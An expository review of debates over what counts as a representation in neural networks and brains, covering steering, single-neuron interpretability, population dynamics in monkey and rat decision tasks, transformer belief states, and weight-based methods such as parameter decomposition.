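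Watt's governor also seems to meet the definition, since anyone who lifts its arms by hand can make the valve close on a slow engine. This renews the worry that the definition is too broad. One reply is that the term "representation" becomes more useful as the range of possible contents grows. Thomson and Piccinini observe that neuroscientists rarely say that a single light receptor represents the visual world, but constantly say this of the retina's output cells, which summarise a much richer stimulus. On this view, the governor has a representation, but an uninteresting one, and the term becomes useful when there are many patterns and the relations between them matter.

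Much work on language models uses a looser standard than Harding's. Researchers find a pattern from which they can decode a property, then check that changing the pattern changes the output. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) organises a survey of more than 200 papers around these two steps. This standard doesn't require a test for error, but steering often provides one, because it is usually demonstrated by making a model treat an input as something it is not. The more important difference is that Harding's tests of use are stricter. They require a loss on a particular task, or a change that the proposed content predicts, whereas almost any large change to a network's activity will change its output somehow.

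### Adding and removing directions

Most experiments of this kind treat a concept as a direction in the state space of the residual stream. Let x be the stream's value at some layer and v a vector of length 1 along a direction that came from a probe or a sparse autoencoder. The two basic interventions are

x′ = x + αv (add the direction, with strength α)

x′ = x − (x·v)v (remove it)

where x·v measures how far x already extends along v. The rest of the network then runs as usual on x′. Researchers call the first intervention steering.

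Some concepts need more than one direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) grouped the dictionary directions of sparse autoencoders by how closely they aligned. They then rebuilt the activation vectors from one group at a time and plotted the results. In the small language model GPT-2, the days of the week appeared in order around a circle in one group's plot, and other groups showed the same pattern for months and for the years of the twentieth century. They also tested whether each group's shape could be split into two simpler features that were either statistically independent or never active together. The circles were among the hardest to split.

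A circle is a convenient layout for calendar arithmetic. If day k lies at an angle of 2πk/7, moving m days ahead is a turn of 2πm/7, so two days after Saturday is Monday without a special rule for the end of the week. Engels and colleagues intervened on the circles in two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and found that the models use them to do this arithmetic. This supports the idea that the arrangement of patterns carries content, as Thomson and Piccinini's condition about similar states would suggest.

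Interventions can also target the intermediate steps a model takes to reach an answer. Arora and colleagues studied questions that require a model to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. They found small sets of neurons for separate steps, such as city to state, and could change the answer by steering them. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, read out the concepts that a model is ready to put into words, and report reasoning that never appears in its output. An April 2026 study on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability research, found representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that influence what the model writes. These states would have been hard to find from the text of an answer or a list of weights.

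### The return to single neurons

Researchers who read activity patterns disagree about which units to read. Early researchers looked at single neurons and kept finding ones that responded to unrelated things, most famously a neuron in an image model that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding, and much of the field turned to sparse autoencoders.

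*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that this had been a misreading. Cammarata had helped find the original examples. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) had one main job. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent disorder to neurons that come to respond to associated text. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain those letters.

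The 90% figure is rough, and Cammarata calls the whole argument a working hypothesis. The percentage depends on the weakest activation one counts and on what one considers a single job. According to *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, researchers use several criteria for whether a unit has one meaning, and the same unit can meet one and fail another.

A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), offers firmer evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero on every pass raised the model's loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text, by only 2.9%. AI agents then experimented on individual neurons and wrote a short description of each. With the description alone, a second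 model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these simulated values in place of a disabled neuron undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. Using the descriptions, a model could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

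Random text is a lenient comparison because most passages have nothing to do with any given neuron. The simulation and the writing test are more convincing because a vague description would fail both. The researchers accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

The sparsity result depends on the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) fixed the rise in loss at the same 2.9% and counted how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep per token. The share fell as models grew, from 37.9% to 21.5% across the Gemma 3 family, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has so many more neurons. Nobody can read an explanation with 286,000 parts, even if each part is clear. Narrow tasks need far fewer neurons. Arora and colleagues found that about 100 were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their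 subjects. The blog post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that the choice of test prompts matters a lot, because interpretability was meant to help with unexpected behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published through Anthropic's fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) interpret a neuron by what it adds to the residual stream as well as by what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for two unrelated inputs, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", so judged by its output, it has a single function. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

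This supports reading neurons, but it also moves the position somewhat closer to its rivals. A neuron's activation is a single number, and the vector it multiplies is part of the weights. Shone and Dunlap interpreted these vectors with the Jacobian lens, the readout used in the work of Gurnee and colleagues. Anthropic explains that the lens averages Jacobians, the tables of small effects described in the first section, over many token positions. The resulting interpretation of a pattern therefore depends partly on what the model tends to do with that pattern next.

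Results from older image models also differ from those from recent language models. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, explanations based on neurons did worse than ones based on principal components. Cammarata found that changes in architecture alone made the last layer of another early image model almost fully legible, so the AlexNet result may not apply to other models. The dispute is about which axes to use to describe the patterns, and both sides hold that the patterns have content.

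### Why researchers start with activity

Starting with activity is also practical when studying a brain, because researchers can record thousands of cells at once but cannot measure the strength of every synapse. Activity is often all they have. It loses this advantage in a language model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers can observe such a network exactly and intervene on it anywhere, but they also know every weight.

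A better argument for reading activity patterns is that each token produces far fewer activations than the model has weights. A standard MLP layer with m neurons and a residual stream of width d produces m activations per token and has 2dm weights. That is 2d weights for every activation, or several thousand in a model of ordinary size. The figures for the largest Gemma 3 model imply about 1.3 million neurons and 27 billion weights. But this comparison covers only one token. After about 20,000 tokens, the model has produced more neuron activations than it has weights.

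Activity is also easier to connect with human concepts. A researcher who wants to know how a model handles deception can collect honest and deceptive text, run the model on both and compare the patterns. The weights can't be compared this way because they are the same for every input. However, a probe can find only what somebody thought to label. Sparse autoencoders need no labels, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that they rely on the assumption that concepts are sparse and lie along straight lines.

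### Information that a network does not use

The most serious objection to reading patterns is that a researcher may decode something that plays no part in what the network does. Engels and colleagues cite an example from Hanna and colleagues, who found that a model's activity arranged the numbers from 0 to 100 in a U-shape, but that this shape did not cause the model's behaviour. Successful decoding is therefore evidence for only the first of Harding's tests.

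A successful intervention is evidence for the second, and sometimes for the third. If adding v makes a model behave as though Z were present, across many inputs and without spoiling unrelated tasks, then something along v affects how the model handles Z, though it may not be the concept the researcher had in mind. A direction labelled "deception" might also carry fiction or role-play, and steering along it would change those too. A large α can also push the network into states that no real text would produce, just as a current through an electrode produces activity that a monkey's brain may never produce on its own. An effect at realistic strengths is better evidence that the network normally uses the pattern.

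A failed intervention is harder to interpret. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. If disabling one of them has no effect, that doesn't show that the model doesn't use it, because other neurons may supply the same information.

The best place in a model to detect a property is not always the best place to change it. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that single neurons in open-weight models steered behaviour about as well as trained methods did, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A classifier can use any trace that harmful text leaves in the activity, whether or not later layers respond to it. Its accuracy is what matters to someone who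 only wants to detect harmful text, but it is a poor guide to what information the model uses.

Even interventions can mislead without a proper comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "active" regions, because they had run many statistical tests without correcting for their number. Probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. An obvious alternative is an untrained copy of the same network. If a method gives equally good results on the copy, those results reflect the input or the method and reveal little about what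 the model learned.

Intervening at one layer also doesn't show how later layers turn the change into a different answer. Anthropic (2025) describes its approach as first identifying features, then tracing the circuits through which they interact. Tracing these circuits helps explain the results of steering. In May 2026, Purvi Goel and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model's behaviour.

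## The view that patterns are states the dynamics create

If a feature's downstream connections predict the effect of steering it, then knowing what a pattern does requires some knowledge of the process it belongs to. A third group of researchers starts from this dependence. They still use the word "representation", but they hold that a network's dynamics create its representations. On this view, state spaces and the movements through them explain behaviour, while single neurons and their connections explain the shape of those spaces.

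Vyas and colleagues call one research programme of this kind "computation through neural population dynamics". It writes the update rule for a population of neurons in continuous time:

dx/dt = f(x, u)

where x lists the firing rates, u is the input from outside and f stands for the circuit. An input can have two effects here. It can add evidence to a computation, or it can change the dynamics under which the circuit handles other evidence. Nobody can write down f for a piece of brain, so researchers train an artificial recurrent network to reproduce the recordings or to perform the animal's task. They then study the trained network as a stand-in.

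### States that outlast their input

Schöner (2019) argues in *The Dynamics of Neural Populations Capture the Laws of the Mind* that representations are attractors. Eye movements change visual input roughly every 300 milliseconds, and activity in neural populations evolves over 100 to 350 milliseconds. Yet experience stays coherent for seconds or minutes, so something inside the brain must keep activity going. Schöner proposes that recurrent connections do this. Through them, neurons with similar tuning excite each other and neurons with different tuning inhibit each other, which produces a peak of activity that sustains itself.

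A single unit that feeds back on itself shows the principle:

du/dt = −u − 5 + s + w·g(u)

Here s is the input, w is the strength of the feedback, and g(u) is 1 when u is above zero and 0 otherwise. When w is 4 and the input rises from zero, the unit stays "off" at s − 5 until s passes 5, then jumps to "on" at s − 1. It stays on until s falls below 1. An input of 3 can therefore leave the unit at −2 or at 2, depending on the unit's earlier state. If w is 6, the unit stays on even after the input returns to zero.

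Schöner calls the upward jump the detection instability and models working memory as the state that outlasts its input. Thinking also requires leaving such states. In Schöner's account, a population that represents an intention prepares a second, inhibitory population for the expected outcome. When input matching that outcome arrives, the second population shuts down the first, and another intention can become active.

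Schöner also claims that neural populations are the privileged level of description, by analogy with a laser, in which one light wave determines when some 10²² atoms emit. The claim is a hypothesis, and Schöner concedes that processes spanning multiple scales could undermine the separation between neurons and populations.

### Monkeys that judged colour or motion

Several later studies revisit an experiment from *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (Mante, Sussillo and colleagues, 2013). Two monkeys watched a field of moving red and green dots. Depending on a cue, they had to report either the main direction of motion or the more common colour by looking at one of two targets. Motion and colour varied independently, so they often indicated different targets.

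The monkeys could have managed this by filtering out the irrelevant signal before it reached the brain areas that decide. To test this, the researchers recorded 388 single neurons and 1,014 small clusters in and around the frontal eye field, a part of the prefrontal cortex that helps control eye movements. Most neurons responded to a mixture of motion, colour, context and choice, so the researchers analysed the population as a whole. They kept the first 12 principal components of its activity and used regression to find one axis for each of the four variables.

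While the dots were on the screen, the state drifted along the choice axis towards one end or the other. Motion and colour pushed it sideways. Stronger signals pushed it further, and irrelevant signals pushed it almost as far as relevant ones. Strong motion that the monkey was supposed to ignore pushed the state further along the motion axis than moderate motion that it was supposed to report. Yet the strong motion had almost no effect on the monkey's answer, while the moderate motion had a large effect.

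During the motion task, the monkey's prefrontal cortex represented colour by the first of Harding's tests, but the monkey did not take colour into account. Somebody who had only trained probes on these recordings would find the representation and might wrongly infer that the monkey was using the colour information.

The readouts did rule out some explanations. They showed more irrelevant motion than they should have if the brain filtered it out early. The axes also kept nearly the same directions in both contexts, which counts against the idea that the cue rotates the motion or choice axis so that the two line up only when motion matters. The evidence is less clear for colour in one monkey, whose colour pattern closely resembled the choice pattern, and the researchers could neither accept nor reject early filtering there. They had also recorded most of the neurons in separate sessions, so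 the trajectories are averages and don't show the activity in any single trial.

### How the network discards a signal

Mante and colleagues then trained a recurrent network on a similar task. It received noisy motion and colour signals along with a context signal, and had to output +1 or −1. The researchers specified the right answers but not how to reach them. The network's activity trajectories resembled the monkeys', except that only the monkeys' curved back to the choice axis before the dots disappeared.

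A search for fixed points found two line attractors, one for each context. As in the review-reading networks, the position along each line was a running total of evidence. But a brief pulse of either signal moved the state partly along the line in both contexts, so this movement alone could not determine which signal the network added up.

Two variables are enough to show how this works. Let a be the position along the line and b the displacement away from it:

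da/dt = kb

db/dt = −b

When b is zero, nothing changes, so every such state is a fixed point. As b shrinks back to zero after a pulse, it moves a by k times the initial value of b. A pulse of (a₀, b₀) therefore eventually moves the state along the line of fixed points by a₀ + kb₀. Suppose a motion pulse is (1, 1) and a colour pulse is (1, −1). With k = 1, motion moves the state by 2 and colour by 0. With k = −1, motion moves it by 0 and colour by 2. Immediately after the pulse, however, the state has moved by 1 along the line in every case.

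The vector (1, k) corresponds to what Mante and colleagues call the selection vector, and its dot product with the pulse gives the final movement along the line. In their network, the context signal changed the direction of the selection vector, which was always at right angles to the irrelevant input. Irrelevant evidence entered the network, and the network's relaxation then undid its effect on the choice, a process that even an accurate readout of colour would not have revealed.

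### Several mechanisms for one task

The trained network shows one way to solve the task, but the monkeys may have used another. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) fitted models to monkeys' prefrontal activity and found two that fit equally well. The recurrent dynamics changed with the context in one model, while the inputs changed slightly in the other.

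Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, worked out the full range of possibilities for networks whose line attractors are parallel across contexts. If s is the selection vector and i the input pulse, then the difference that context makes to a pulse's final effect is

Δ(s·i) = s̄·Δi + Δs·ī

where Δ means the difference between the contexts and a bar means their average. The change in the input, Δi, can in turn lie along the line attractor or at right angles to it. In the two-variable model, each of the three changes can make a motion pulse count in the motion context and not in the colour context:

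| What the context changes | k (motion / colour context) | Motion pulse (motion / colour context) | Shift along the line just after the pulse | Final shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent dynamics | 1 / −1 | (1, 1) / (1, 1) | 1 / 1 | 2 / 0 |
| Input, at right angles to the line | 1 / 1 | (1, 1) / (1, −1) | 1 / 1 | 2 / 0 |
| Input, along the line | 0 / 0 | (2, 1) / (0, 1) | 2 / 0 | 2 / 0 |

Pagan and colleagues also found that the linear approximation Mante and colleagues had applied to their network could not have detected a change in the inputs. Using a better approximation, they found that 1,000 newly trained networks still relied mostly on changed recurrent dynamics. But they could also build networks with any mixture of the three mechanisms, and all of these produced averaged trajectories like the monkeys'. Training had found only a narrow range of the possible solutions, which is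 a reason for caution when using a trained network as a model of a brain.

To tell the mechanisms apart, Pagan and colleagues trained rats on an auditory version of the task. The rats heard 1.3 seconds of short tones, about 40 a second, each high or low and from the left or the right. Depending on the context, they had to report which side or which pitch had been more common. Because the researchers knew exactly when each tone came, they could estimate its separate effect on the neurons. In some rats, the effects of relevant and irrelevant tones on the choice axis differed almost at once, as in the last row of the table, while in others the difference grew gradually. This timing could also differ between location and pitch in the same rat.

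If a rat's brain needs time to cancel an irrelevant tone, an irrelevant tone just before the decision should sway the rat almost as much as a relevant one. If the brain treats the two differently from the start, the timing should not matter. The researchers measured the neural effect from tones in the first half of each trial and the behavioural effect from tones in the second half, and the two were correlated as predicted (r = −0.73). The correlation comes from only seven rats, with two features each, and some rats contributed far fewer neurons than others. The method also cannot distinguish between the first two rows of the table, so it remains unknown whether the recurrent dynamics change with context in these rats, as they did in Mante and colleagues' network.

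The patterns may also change during a decision. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, found that prefrontal activity carries both relevant and irrelevant evidence in two phases. The state first moves in a straight line as evidence accumulates, then rotates. A probe fitted to the first phase might therefore do badly in the second.

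### What carries the content

If nearly every neuron responds to a mixture of motion, colour, context and choice, it is hard to say which part of the brain carries which content. Philosophers call whatever carries a content its vehicle. Nicholas Shea had interpreted the experiment as having one vehicle for context and another that varied with both motion and colour, with a later stage that turned them into a choice. Burnston, in *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience*, objects that one could just as well count two input vehicles, or a single vehicle with three dimensions. Burnston also finds no separate stages, because the population has a position on all four axes at every moment.

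Burnston instead identifies vehicles by how they affect the dynamics. A system has distinct vehicles for motion and colour if variation in each affects the dynamics differently, and if those effects together accomplish the task. The two vehicles can then share all their neurons.

A signal that can be read out may still fail this criterion. Some cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area involved in choosing between rewards, fire in proportion to the value of the option that a monkey chooses. Burnston describes a study by Laurence Hunt and colleagues, who found that activity across the whole population rises faster when the values are high. Once they allowed for the speed of this rise, chosen value no longer helped to explain the cells' firing. They concluded that the signal was a by-product of how the population moves towards a choice. A probe could still read chosen value from the cells,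 but it would suggest that the decision includes a step for computing this value, when there may be no such step. Signals for the values of the individual options remained after the same correction, so the analysis did not explain away every signal.

### Belief states in a transformer

The artificial counterpart has the advantage that researchers know exactly what process produced the data. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models. Such a model moves between hidden states with fixed probabilities and emits a token at each move. An observer who knows the model but sees only the tokens can assign a probability to each hidden state. This list of probabilities, η, is the observer's belief state, and each new token x changes it to

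η′ = ηT^(x) / (ηT^(x)**1**)

The table T^(x) gives the probability of emitting x while moving from each hidden state to each other one. **1** is a column of ones, so the division makes the new probabilities add up to one. The formula is an update rule that produces the belief states.

One simple process repeats 0, 1 and then a random bit. Suppose an observer starts without knowing the position in the cycle. After seeing 0 and then 1, the observer knows that a random bit comes next, then a 0. After 1 and then 0, the last 0 may have been either the fixed one or the random one. The next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in both cases, but the chance that the token after it is 0 is 100% in the first case and 25% in the second. A network trained only to predict the next token might seem to have no reason to distinguish the two cases.

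In the main experiment, the process had three hidden states. Its belief states form a fractal inside a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one hidden state. Shai and colleagues used linear regression to find this shape in the 64-dimensional residual stream of the last layer. The fit still held when they fitted the regression on only 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the shape collapsed to a point.

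A second process had 36 belief states, many of which predicted the same next token. The predicted geometry appeared in all the layers together but not in the last layer alone. The distances between activity patterns matched the distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) much more closely than they matched the differences in next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The transformer had therefore kept distinctions that matter only for predicting later tokens.

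The regression is an ordinary readout, but the researchers needed a theory of how beliefs change to know what shape to look for. By itself, a regression meets only the first of Harding's tests. The theory's update rule describes an ideal observer who revises the last belief, whereas a transformer uses attention to gather information from all the earlier tokens. In follow-up work, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) found that attention carries out a constrained, parallel version of belief updating, and that the constraints predict the geometry of the activations in detail. Both studies used artificial processes with known hidden states. Nobody has such a model of ordinary language, so it is much harder to say what belief states a large language model should have.

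### Whether this settles the dispute

A follower of Skarda and Freeman could accept this whole account of the monkeys except for the labels. They would say that the line attractor and the selection vector explain the choice, and that the colour axis exists because the experimenters chose to look for colour. Burnston replies that a population's state space has as many dimensions as the population has neurons, and that we can tell which dimensions matter only from the animal's task. The selection vector also explains the choice only because it is at right angles to the irrelevant input, and we can't say which input is irrelevant without mentioning colour and motion.

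The critic can answer that "caused by colour" describes the state as well as "about colour" does. The two descriptions differ when a state is mistaken. Mante and colleagues found that when the monkeys chose the wrong target on trials with weak signals, activity along the input axes pointed towards that target. The activity may have misrepresented the dots, or the signals may have been so weak that the dots by chance briefly favoured that target. An experimenter would have to alter the activity to find out.

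Those who read activity patterns can reply that they already hold the middle position, since they never denied that dynamics produce the patterns. The context also had its own axis, so a complete readout of the monkey's state would include it. On their view, the selection vector explains how the brain uses the colour signal but doesn't change the signal's content.

Much of this is a disagreement about where to draw the line between what a pattern represents and how the network uses it. The middle position does not resolve it, because it assumes the weaker definition of representation that Skarda and Freeman's followers reject. But the position leads to predictions that readouts alone do not, so it does more than rename things. Averaged trajectories looked alike across all the networks Pagan and colleagues constructed, while the response to single pulses predicted which rats would be swayed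 by a late, irrelevant tone.

Its supporters also disagree about which patterns count as representations. Schöner reserves the term for stable states, which would exclude both the monkeys' colour signal, because it fades before the dots disappear, and the transformer's belief states, because they change with each token. Burnston's criterion admits the colour signal. Others require that a state can occur without its usual cause, as when someone pictures red in the dark. The monkey experiment did not test for that. Even Burnston defends only a limited realism, in which contents stay closely tied to the task and the surroundings. Burnston says one can accept this realism and still doubt that brains contain the kind of content a sentence expresses.

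## The case for starting from the weights and how they were learned

Researchers usually begin by recording a network's activity, whether they read patterns or follow trajectories. With a language model, they could begin with the weights instead, and a fourth group argues that they should. In this group's view, the weights contain the network's whole procedure, while recorded activity reflects both that procedure and regularities in the data. Some start even earlier, with the training that set the weights.

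### Features of the activations and features of the model

A feature of the activations is a direction that helps describe the recorded activation vectors compactly, while a feature of the model is a variable that the network's later steps use. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, mention the concern that methods based on activations may miss some of the causal structure in the weights. Such methods may also find structure that the network ignores. Suppose a network's two inputs always lie on a complicated curve, but the network processes each input separately. A tool that compresses the activations will find the curve, even though it plays no part in the computation. The same can happen with language models, because text contains more regularities than any finite model can use.

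A sparse autoencoder can also learn different features from the ones the network uses. For example, a layer might handle blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. Its activation vector for each object would be the sum of a colour direction (b or r) and a shape direction (s or c), so a red square would be r + s. Later layers would read colour and shape separately. A dictionary that matched the network would have the entries b, r, s and c, and each object would use two of them. But a dictionary with the entries b + s, r + s, b + c and r + c would describe the same vectors more sparsely, because each object would use only one.

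Training a sparse autoencoder amounts to minimising something like

error in rebuilding the vector + λ × number of active entries

Both dictionaries rebuild every vector perfectly. The penalty is 2λ for separate colours and shapes and λ for whole objects, so the whole-object dictionary has the lower loss at any positive λ. Some autoencoders penalise the total size of the activations instead of counting them, but this also favours whole objects. If b, r, s and c are perpendicular and every dictionary entry has length 1, the activations for a red square total 1 + 1 = 2 with separate colours and shapes and √2, about 1.41, with whole objects.

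The difference appears on inputs unlike those in the autoencoder's training data. If that data contained no red circles, three entries would cover all of it. The autoencoder could not rebuild r + c from those entries, because doing so would take a negative amount of "blue square" and most sparse autoencoders allow only positive amounts. The network might still handle its first red circle correctly, since it reads "red" and "circle" separately.

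In another example, a layer of ten neurons computes the square of a number x between 0 and 10:

a_i = max(0, x − i), for i = 0, 1, …, 9

y = a_0 + 2(a_1 + a_2 + … + a_9)

When x is 3, the first three neurons have values 3, 2 and 1 and the rest are 0, so y = 3 + 2(2 + 1) = 9. The output equals x² at every whole number and is at most 0.25 too high in between. Later layers receive only y, so they depend on a single direction in this layer's ten-dimensional state space, (1, 2, 2, …, 2). Changes along the nine perpendicular directions have no effect on them.

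The activations don't single out that direction. If the inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 10, the variance of the first neuron is about 270 times that of the last. Principal component analysis looks for directions of high variance, so it would give the last neuron hardly any weight, even though the output weights that neuron twice as heavily as the first.

Anyone can find the right direction here by looking at the output weights. That would be much harder if a layer of 40,000 neurons computed 80,000 such functions, each using ten neurons. Each neuron would contribute to about 20 functions, and nothing about training a dictionary on the activations would make its entries align with the directions that later layers use. The entries might still look meaningful, because each function would be active on a recognisable kind of input.

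There may be no single right dictionary. A network could place a thousand animals in a 50-dimensional space of attributes such as size and furriness. The part of the network that stores facts about elephants would read the elephant direction, while a part that deals with allergies would read furriness. The activation vector can be written as a sum over animals or as a sum over attributes, but adding the two sums gives twice the vector, so no single dictionary can supply the variables that both parts use. The weights of each part would show which direction it reads.

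These are thought experiments, and they show only that the two kinds of feature can differ.

### Strong signals and weak ones

In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) measured one such difference in a small network trained to compute two unrelated yes-or-no features of a list of binary inputs. One feature was easy to compute because a weighted sum of the inputs determined it, while the other was highly nonlinear. The network computed both perfectly on new inputs, and its last layer used the same kind of linear classification for each. Yet in the layer just before, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in activity and the hard one for only about 5%. Even the units that carried information about the hard feature mostly varied with the easy one. A plot of the top principal components showed clear clusters for the easy feature and almost no trace of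 the hard one.

Simple features take up more of the variance partly because networks tend to learn them first. When the researchers trained a network on the hard feature before the easy one, the gap in variance narrowed. Making one feature more common in the data had a similar effect to making it easier.

The other cause is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several incompatible ways. For example, to detect whether exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is on, one network might add the outputs of a unit for "A only" and a unit for "B only". Another might subtract the output of a unit for "both" from that of a unit for "at least one".

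| A | B | Exactly one on? | "A only", "B only" | "At least one", "both" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 0 | 1 | yes | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | 0 | yes | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | 1 | no | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |

The first network gives the same pattern when both inputs are off as when both are on, and the second gives the same pattern whichever single input is on. Each merges two cases that the other separates, so no formula can convert either set of patterns into the other. When a large network mixes several such codes, the variance due to the hard feature is spread thinly over many dimensions.

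This distorts comparisons between networks. In representational similarity analysis, researchers measure how similar a network's patterns are for every pair of inputs, then check whether another network or a brain has the same similarities. By this measure, networks that had learned both tasks looked very similar to networks that had learned only the easy one. Networks trained on several hard tasks resembled each other less than they resembled networks trained on easy tasks with the same inputs. A neuroscientist who relied on this comparison would misjudge what these networks do.

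The variance is still informative, though, because the easy feature does affect the output and a strong signal takes a larger disturbance to override. The last layer also reads the hard feature, and a probe trained to look for it could find it too.

### The same function from different patterns

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, asked how far a network's function constrains its patterns at all. The simplest case has one input, one hidden unit and one output:

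h = ax, y = bh

The output depends only on the product ab of the hidden unit's input weight a and output weight b. The network copies its input both when a = b = 1 and when a = 3 and b = 1/3, but the hidden unit's activity is three times as large in the second case. If a network has two such channels for two equally variable inputs, one with a = 3 and the other with a = 1, the first input accounts for 90% of the hidden variance even though the network copies both equally well.

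With more hidden units, the weights can vary far more without changing the outputs. If W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices of a two-layer linear network, then QW₁ and W₂Q⁻¹ give the same outputs for any invertible matrix Q. Braun and colleagues worked out every set of weights that solves a given task in such a network. In one solution to a task about categories of things, the hidden patterns formed the outline of an elephant when plotted. They then trained a nonlinear network to recognise handwritten digits and adjusted its weights until the hidden activity for 1,024 images looked like a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned every training image to the same class as before.

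They also randomly varied the weights of linear networks within the set of solutions. The outputs on the training data did not change, but a decoder trained on the initial hidden patterns soon failed, much as the odour classifiers did in Schoonover and colleagues' mouse study. A brain's activity patterns may therefore drift without affecting the circuit's function.

Trained networks do not usually contain elephants, and Braun and colleagues suggest a reason. In the one-unit network, suppose that small random errors of variance σ² affect both weights. The output error is then roughly proportional to

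σ²(a² + b²)

because an error in one weight is multiplied by the other. This comes to 2σ² when a = b = 1 and about 9.1σ² when a = 3 and b = 1/3. In the larger linear networks, the solutions that best withstand such errors all have the same similarities between patterns, and the task and data determine what those are. Robustness to noise in the input did not have this effect, and neither did good performance on new data. So similar patterns in two systems may reflect a shared need to tolerate unreliable connections, which is plausible for brains, since synapses fluctuate.

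### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

An autoencoder's features might also come mainly from the text. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In some copies, the random weights had the same mean and variance as the trained ones. A language model explained each feature from examples, and the researchers scored how well the explanation picked out the tokens that activated the feature.

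In many settings, the explanations for the random models scored about as well as those for the trained ones, and the gap was narrower in the larger models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where the same token received a new random vector each time it appeared. The researchers suggest that text is already sparse, because most concepts are absent from most sentences, and that a random network preserves or increases this sparseness.

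Features in the random models tended to respond to one token or a handful of tokens at every depth. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they were more abstract. Sparse autoencoders may therefore still find things that a network has learned, but Heap and colleagues show that a good average score for explanations is weak evidence that they have.

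### Computing on encrypted activity

Lampinen and colleagues point to homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting them, as an example of how much patterns and computation could differ. In a simplified scheme with whole numbers, the key is a secret odd number, say 101. A person encrypts a 1 by adding a multiple of 101 to a small odd number, and a 0 by adding a multiple of 101 to a small even number. A 1 could therefore become 7 + 7 × 101 = 714 or 3 + 9 × 101 = 912, and a 0 could become 4 + 5 × 101 = 509. Anyone who knows the secret number can divide by it and see whether the remainder is odd or even.

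Somebody who doesn't know it can still compute. The sum 714 + 912 = 1,626 leaves a remainder of 10, which is even and so stands for 0, the right answer to "is exactly one of these a 1?" The product, 651,168, leaves 21, which stands for 1, the right answer to "are both of these 1?" Those two operations are enough to build any logical computation, as long as the remainders stay small. (Practical schemes use far larger numbers and have ways of keeping the remainders down.)

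A network that worked like this would reason systematically about things that no ordinary probe could find in its activity. But if its final output were readable, its weights would have to include the means of decryption, which can't be read from the activity patterns, though it might be just as hard to find in the weights. There is no sign that training produces such networks, and Lampinen and colleagues note that the computations are too slow for many practical uses. The example therefore shows only that computation doesn't require a readable code.

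### Splitting the weights into parts

A network's weights don't come divided into meaningful parts, so supporters of this position need a way to divide them in order to understand them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced parameter decomposition, which looks for simple parts that add up to the original weights. The network should need only a few of these parts for any one input.

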